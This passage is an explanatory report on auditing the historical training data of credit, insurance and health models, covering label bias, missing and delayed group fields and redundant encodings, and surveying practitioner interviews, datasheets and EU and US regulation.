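| Merged code | Field history, totals, change date, fresh labels | A code's count jumps or splits when the form changes | The code never changed and its total is plausible |
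| Informative blanks | Blanks and times, change date, expert review | Markers alone predict nearly as well as the full record | Staff habits stayed the same throughout the data |
| Past treatment | Field history, expert review | A known danger appears to be protective | Nobody recorded the treatment |
| Selective labels | Field history, second outcome for the people left out | The ranking fails among people whom the past decision excluded | No outcome exists for them |

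The tests for past treatment and selective labels are the weakest because both problems concern events that never happened. For a proxy label or a merged code, the correct answer often exists in a ledger or a chart, and the auditor only has to hire someone to look it up.

### Data bias profiles

An auditor with no old forms, second outcome or budget for experts can still calculate some warning signs from the dataset itself. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, combine three of them in a *data bias profile*, partly to help developers document their data under the EU's AI Act:

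- *Representation difference* is the advantaged group's share of the records minus the disadvantaged group's share.
- *Separation difference* measures how much better a model distinguishes positive from negative cases when the positive cases belong to the advantaged group. It is meant to reveal label bias.
- *Proxy strength* is the AUROC of a model that predicts people's group from the other fields.

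Ceccon and colleagues tested the profile by damaging seven public datasets in known ways. Each measure generally responded to the kind of damage it was meant to detect and only slightly to the others, although separation difference barely changed in one dataset.

They also compared how much harm each kind of damage did. In census data on income, a model correctly identified high earners 8 percentage points more often among men than among women. Removing 80% of the women from the training data widened the gap only to 9 points, while relabelling 20% of the high-earning women as low earners widened it to 21. Label bias generally did the most harm where proxies were strong. This suggests that a developer who suspects the labels should fix them before collecting more records of the same kind.

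The profile has a serious gap because it can miss bias that comes from a regular rule. Separation difference rises when wrong labels make a group's outcomes harder to predict. In the earlier example of a health programme that selected people by cost, a model that predicted every bill exactly would have a separation difference of 0, even though it would admit far more people from one group than from an equally needy one. Ceccon and colleagues offer no threshold for how much bias is too much, and they note that real differences between groups can look the same as bias. The profile can help an auditor decide where to look first, but a good result doesn't show that the data is unbiased.

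### When no true outcome exists

Rejected loan applicants may have neither a second outcome nor a file from which experts could work out a label. An auditor can then report a range for the default rate, based on stated assumptions. Suppose a lender approved 70% of applicants, of whom 10% defaulted. If the rejected applicants would have defaulted at a rate between 10% and 40%, the rate for all applicants lies between 10% and 19%. A model that predicts 12% for all applicants may be right, but an auditor can't confirm it from the records.

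If the model would pass the audit at one end of the range and fail at the other, the lender needs new evidence, such as the results of a small number of loans approved at random. A more sophisticated analysis of the old records won't replace that evidence.

### Late, missing and estimated group fields

Comparing groups requires knowing who belongs to each one, and this information is often recorded late. *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (Gosciak, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2025) studied 5.3 million adult patients at more than 1,000 American primary care practices. All of them eventually had a race or ethnicity on record, but for 73% it was recorded after the first opportunity to report it, and for more than half it took at least 60 days.

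The researchers then repeated an audit of care in the first quarter of 2018, using the data available at different dates. Of 1.8 million patients, only 59% had a recorded race when the quarter ended. An auditor working at that point would have excluded the rest, who tended to be sicker. The early data understated the rate of a common diabetes test among Hispanic patients by 5.6 percentage points. In Arkansas, the early data showed almost no difference in high blood pressure between Hispanic patients and Asian and Pacific Islander patients, but the complete data showed a difference of more than five points.

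Errors were larger at individual practices, where 13% of the estimates were wrong by more than ten points. The delay also depended on software and on how practices sent their data, so two practices with identical patients could appear to have different disparities. Gosciak and colleagues could measure this only because their database kept a dated copy of every change. In a database that overwrites old values, an auditor sees the completed field and cannot tell that it was blank when somebody used it. An auditor who must report quickly should state how many people have no recorded group and repeat the analysis a year later.

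Gosciak and colleagues found that estimates of the missing values based on names and addresses were fairly accurate for individuals but did not consistently reduce the errors in measured disparities. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) explains that one reason is that the two kinds of error don't cancel if the method tends to assign the wrong group to the same people whose outcomes the model gets wrong. The paper provides formulas for testing how much a result would change under different assumptions about how accurate the estimates are.

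### Why deleting a field may not remove its information

Developers often delete a troubling field, but other fields may carry the same information. In *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?*, Cheng, Gallegos and colleagues (2023) measured this overlap for race and ethnicity in the records of 5.2 million primary care patients. They trained models to predict each patient's recorded group, first from name and address alone and then with more than 1,000 additional items, including diagnoses, procedures, insurance and vital signs.

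Name and address provided most of the information. With those alone, the model's AUROC averaged 0.893 across six groups, and adding all the other items raised it only to 0.907. Models without names and addresses never did as well as models with them. A hospital that deletes race but keeps names and addresses therefore removes little of the information. Deleting names and addresses as well removes much more, but not all of it.

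The result counts against the common claim that race can be inferred almost with certainty once a dataset is large enough. Accuracy was especially poor for small groups. From names and addresses, the model identified only 7% of Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients. But Cheng and colleagues studied structured data, and other kinds of records can reveal more. They cite research in which models predicted patients' race with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.99 from X-rays and up to 0.83 from doctors' notes.

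An auditor can run the same check on any deleted field, whether it recorded race or a forgotten policy code, by training a model to predict it from the remaining fields. If the lender in the worked audit deleted the field for seasonal work but left the old labels uncorrected, a model could still recover much of the same pattern from the applicant's employer and the month of the application. Once the lender corrects the labels, training no longer rewards the model for reproducing that pattern.

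## Auditing in practice: interviews, documentation and law

An audit of old records needs time, access to the original paperwork, and somebody whose job is to find out what the fields mean. Interviews with people who build models suggest that many projects lack at least one of these.

### Problems that surface late

*Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 53 developers in India, the United States and four African countries who worked on models for high-stakes uses such as cancer detection, loans and insurance claims. The researchers were looking for *data cascades*, in which a problem with the data causes further trouble later in the project. Of the developers, 92% had experienced at least one cascade and 45.3% two or more.

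These figures cover more than old recording rules. The most common cascades, which 54.7% of developers reported, came from changes in the physical world, such as wind moving a traffic camera. Some of these took two or three years to appear. Cascades caused by missing documentation, which 20.8% reported, are the closest match to an inherited specification error. In one case, a medical robotics team lost four months of data after collaborators changed the schema without understanding its context. Developers usually discovered such problems by chance, while reading records by hand.

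The developers were recruited from professional networks and described their own projects, so the percentages don't show how common these problems are across the industry. The percentages may also understate the problem of forgotten rules, because developers can't report a rule that nobody has noticed. Developers may be unable to fix even the problems they know about. One developer in India who worked on credit assessment said that 10 to 15% of the past insurance decisions used as labels were wrong, and that nobody could go back and correct them.

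Sambasivan and colleagues blame incentives and training. Developers win jobs and prestige by building models, while careful data work is hard to measure and brings little reward. University courses often use small, clean datasets from public archives, including the UCI archive that distributed the German Credit data with the wrong code table. Good notes can help a great deal. For example, an aquaculture team used a written record of when a lunch break took place to rescue much of an expensive dataset.

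Before developers can study a data field's history, they have to find out whether the field exists. One participant in *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research* (2025) spent about half a year working out what data a partner organisation had. The partner was confident that it held certain records and realised only months later that it did not.

In *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) found similar problems in interviews with 16 practitioners at nine organisations between April and June 2026. Participants described reusing data collected without AI in mind. Each team could explain its own source, model or check, but often nobody was responsible for the whole chain, so a defect could pass through several stages that each looked correct.

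One participant studied car crashes using data recorded inside the vehicles. The most violent crashes destroy the recording equipment, so a seemingly reliable dataset of 10,000 crashes could lack the most serious 10%, which the participant said include 95% of fatal accidents.

Some teams now use models to check their own training data. An engineer told Gopinath and colleagues that their team trains a model, looks for examples where its prediction differs sharply from the label, and corrects those labels. This finds isolated mistakes that people would never have time to look for. But it is poorly suited to finding an old recording rule, because a model learns a consistent rule and its predictions then match the labels that follow it. Most participants in the study worked on cars or telecommunications, and no group consisted of banks, hospitals or insurers, so practice in those institutions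 may differ.

Public bodies that buy a model can know even less about its data than the developers do. *Procurement as Policy* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2019) describes a study in which Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman requested public records about six algorithmic programmes from 42 American agencies. Only Allegheny County supplied both the algorithm and substantial detail about its development. Most agencies had no record of what problem the model was supposed to solve or how to measure its success. Some agencies may have known more than their files showed, and the study is several years old.

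Mulligan and Bamberger attribute the problem partly to procurement rules, which focus on price and fair bidding. They argue that choosing a label or a training dataset is a policy decision, so agencies should give reasons for it, consult experts and let the public take part. A county that trains a model on past arrests, for example, would have to explain why arrests are an acceptable measure of crime.

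### A Danish model built on national registers

Between 2021 and 2023, Ratner and Thylstrup studied a Danish research team that did think carefully about its data (*Citizens' data afterlives*, 2024). The team was developing a model to help social workers judge whether a child was at risk of serious maltreatment. The team trained the model on a national archive of *referrals*, the reports that teachers and others send to the authorities when they are worried about a child. The government had created the archive in 2015, after several scandals, so that municipalities could compare how they handled referrals.

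The data covered 173,044 referrals about 90,644 children. A junior data scientist called them complete because they came from the whole country. No Danish register records maltreatment, so the team used placement outside the home by the authorities within a year as a proxy. That label depends on what caseworkers noticed and decided, as well as what happened to the child.

The team then checked the model against other outcomes, including broken bones, damaged teeth, mental illness and criminal charges. They reasoned that fractures depend less on the judgement of child protection staff than placements do. They kept health records out of the model itself, because a municipality might not be allowed to use a tool that needed them. They also left out ethnicity and gender, but used both afterwards to test whether the scores were biased.

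None of this alerted them to a problem with age. Therese Moreau, a university student with no connection to the project, tested the algorithm for a bachelor's thesis and found that the same report of sexual abuse produced a risk score of 7 for a two-year-old, 9 for a ten-year-old and 10 for a twelve-year-old. The authorities place older children in care more often, and the model had learned this pattern, which would have improved its score in a test on held-out records.

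The researchers acknowledged checking for bias by gender and ethnicity but not considering age. They changed the method to rank children only against others of the same age. This stops the model from overlooking young children simply because caseworkers seldom remove them from home. It also assumes that serious danger is equally common at every age, which may be wrong. Within each age group, the label is still a past decision by caseworkers.

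The team never tested the model on real cases, because its legality was uncertain. Their experience shows the limits of checking a fixed list of protected groups. Moreau found the problem by asking whether a change in one field should affect the score, much as an expert does when reviewing a readable model.

### Datasheets

In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset should come with a *datasheet*, modelled on the documents that accompany electronic components. They published the final version of the proposal in a journal in 2021. The datasheet's questions cover why the dataset was created, what it contains, how it was collected and cleaned, which uses suit it, and who maintains it.

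Some of the questions could expose an old recording rule. The creators must explain why any information is missing from individual records. They must also state whether each value was observed directly, self-reported or inferred from other data, and whether the data were collected in the same period as the events they describe. A good answer would have explained the zeros in the pneumonia data.

However, a datasheet normally describes a dataset as a whole. A lender whose dataset has 200 fields needs a history of each one, because a single status code can change its meaning while the rest of the dataset stays the same. The format also works best when the people who collected the data fill it in. With records from the 1970s, those people have usually left, so the quality of the datasheet is limited by the surviving manuals and memories.

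Most evidence on uptake comes from public datasets. Xinyu Yang, Weixin Liang and James Zou examined 7,433 *dataset cards*, a related kind of documentation, on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. They reported in 2024 that 86% of the 100 most downloaded datasets had a card with every recommended section filled in, compared with 7.9% of datasets that nobody had downloaded. The section on what to consider before using the data had the least text. A completed section may still be wrong, and these figures may not hold for the private records of banks, hospitals and insurers.

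People can also document data routinely without connecting the task to its purpose. Amy Heger and colleagues interviewed 14 practitioners at a large technology company in 2022 and found that they improvised their data documentation. When the researchers gave them a set of documentation questions, the practitioners did not see how their answers related to the risk of harm.

Gopinath and colleagues suggest tying documentation to a particular use, so that a developer must show that the data support a specific claim instead of describing the data as good in general. Hospital bills, for example, could strongly support the claim that a model forecasts cost but give no support to the claim that it finds the sickest patients. Checking each claim separately would have made the problem with the care-management software easier to see.

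### The European AI Act

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring a history of every data field. It sets special duties for *high-risk* systems, including models that assess people's creditworthiness or set prices for life and health insurance. Car and home insurance are not on the list, so these duties may not apply to a model that learns from old territory codes.

The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, covers the data used to train and test these systems. Developers must have suitable practices for examining where the data came from and, for personal data, why they were originally collected. They must state their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent", and identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance with the Act. They must also look for biases that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to illegal discrimination.

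These duties cover what old data fields mean as well as outcomes for groups. A developer who used hospital bills to predict illness would have to write down the assumption that cost represents need, and somebody could then challenge it. But Article 10 does not specify tests for such an assumption. A developer could state a mistaken assumption in good faith and support it with excellent results on held-out records.

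The duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national supervision were behind schedule. They will apply to most stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027. The Luxembourg business federation FEDIL lists credit scoring among these systems. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the duties will apply from 2 August 2028.

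Many older models will be exempt even then. A high-risk system already in use before the relevant date must comply only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A bank that introduces a credit model in November 2027 could therefore keep using it without meeting Article 10. The bank might lose that exemption by retraining the model on new records, if regulators treat retraining as a significant change in design.

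Some organisations that use these systems have a separate duty under the Act. According to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, anyone using AI to judge creditworthiness or set insurance prices must first assess its effect on fundamental rights. That assessment covers who the system affects and how it could harm them, so an organisation could do it thoroughly without looking up what a code meant.

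### American rules for credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars American lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, a lender that wants to use applicants' age as a predictor generally needs a statistically sound scoring system based on people who applied within "a reasonable preceding period of time". The lender must also revalidate the system periodically.

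This keeps very old records out of such a model, but it does not require anyone to find out what the fields mean. Recent records can still follow a rule from decades ago, and revalidating the model on them would then make the error look correct.

Lenders must also give rejected applicants the specific main reasons for the decision. This can reveal a misread code. An applicant told they were rejected for a late payment may know that the entry recorded an agreed payment plan, and can say so. But this relies on applicants to notice and complain, and the lender may treat each complaint as a single wrong entry.

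The main tool for group outcomes has been the *effects test*, under which a neutral practice can be illegal if it disproportionately harms a protected group without a good enough business reason. In April 2025 an executive order required federal agencies to give such cases low priority. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing the test from Regulation B.

The effects test matters for inherited data because a lender using data shaped by a forgotten rule seldom intends to discriminate. Without the test, an applicant would have to show that the lender treated people differently because of their group. Supporters of the change argue that the Act prohibits only such treatment, and that the effects test pushes lenders to manage their results by race.

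### American rules for insurance and medical software

A 2021 Colorado law prohibits insurers from using outside consumer data, or models based on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability and other characteristics. The state's rules for governing these models took effect for life insurers in November 2023 and expanded to car and health insurers in October 2025. Insurers must test for unfair discrimination and keep an inventory of the outside data and models they use.

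The law therefore focuses on group outcomes. It also covers outside sources such as credit files and shopping habits, but many of the oldest codes are in an insurer's own policy files. An insurer could list every outside source correctly and still not know how an underwriter assigned a class in 1975.

The state insurance commissioners' model bulletin covers data in more detail. The NAIC adopted it in December 2023, and about half the states had issued versions by 2025. It calls for insurers to have a written AI programme that covers the age, quality and suitability of data and their *lineage*, meaning where they came from and how they changed. A full record of lineage would include the conversion of old codes after a takeover. But the bulletin explains how regulators intend to apply existing law and creates no new legal duties, so its effect depends on what examiners request.

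A federal rule published in January 2024 required developers of certified health-record systems to give users standard information about the predictive tools they supply. From January 2025, this information had to include how the developer selected the training data, whether race was an input, how well the data matched the intended setting, and how the developer checked the tool for fairness. In December 2025, the health department proposed withdrawing these requirements as part of a wider reduction in its rules for certified software.

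The rule covers where a dataset came from better than what its fields mean. A hospital could learn from it that a sepsis model uses laboratory results from several health systems, but not necessarily that one of those systems stored unmeasured results as normal. If the rule were withdrawn, hospitals would have to request even the basic information through their contracts. Large hospitals may be able to insist on it, but small ones have less bargaining power.

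### Should organisations have to look for missing data?

In *Artificial intelligence and algorithmic exclusion*, Tucker (2025) argues that laws on AI fairness overlook people whose data are missing when a model has to make a decision. Tucker calls the resulting harm *algorithmic exclusion* and compares it to a satellite navigation system in a tunnel, which cannot give directions without the car's current position, even if its map is perfect. An audit that compares approval rates by race would miss people the model never scored.

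Tucker's main example is rent, which credit files normally leave out even though they record mortgage payments. Years of paying rent on time therefore don't improve a tenant's score. This omission affects some groups more than others, since White people make up 64% of American homeowners in Tucker's figures but only 41% of renters. Tucker proposes that laws name exclusion as well as bias, that audits identify who lacks the necessary data, and that credit agencies tell people which missing information could have changed a decision.

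Tucker expects the proposal to have a modest cost because it would not require companies to collect new data. Many companies already check for gaps in their data to improve their models, and those that ignore gaps risk lawsuits. Tucker also argues that missing data are easier to audit than bias, because software can detect an empty field.

Software would not have detected that zeros in the pneumonia data stood for unmentioned findings, or that substance-use claims were missing from research files. To find such gaps in old records, an auditor needs to know the recording rule or have an outside total to compare with the data.

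Filling the gaps costs more than documenting them. One company charges tenants $5 a month to send their rent payments to credit bureaus, and small landlords may find reporting too expensive. Tucker acknowledges that compulsory rent reporting could raise rents, and that nobody knows how much it would improve credit scores or reduce racial differences in them. Missed payments would be reported too, which could lower some tenants' scores.

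More complete data can also harm the people they describe. Tucker gives the example of US immigration authorities, who use detailed records to find people without legal status, and accepts that the proposal makes sense only when a prediction benefits the person. People who have deliberately kept their data out of such systems would be exempt. But a blank field, such as an unanswered question on race in Medicare's records, rarely shows whether somebody made that choice, so an exemption would work only if forms recorded why a field was blank.

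Auditors need sensitive characteristics such as race and sex to compare groups, but Regulation B generally forbids American lenders to ask about them for loans other than mortgages. Although the ban is meant to stop lenders from using the answers, it also leaves auditors to estimate these characteristics from names and addresses.

The European Union has made a narrow exception in a new Article 4a, which lets developers and users of AI systems process sensitive data to detect and correct bias only when this is strictly necessary and other data, including artificial or anonymous data, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data, keep it from other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the permitted storage period ends. The article supports the existing duty of high-risk system developers to look for bias, but creates no such duty for other systems. National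 Law Review reports that the EU's data protection authorities had asked for strict limits of this kind while the proposal was under discussion.

Deleting the data protects people from its later theft or use for another purpose. But it also makes an audit harder to repeat after a form changes, since the auditor may have to collect the same sensitive information again.

These objections apply much more strongly to comparing groups than to tracing the history of the fields. A lender can learn from an old manual or a retired manager that code 7 once included winter payment plans, without knowing anyone's race. The work takes staff time, which is harder for a small company to spare, and some old fields will turn out to be harmless. A reasonable duty could therefore start with checks of the label and the fields that most affect a model's predictions, and require sensitive data only when those checks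 cannot settle whether the model harms a particular group.
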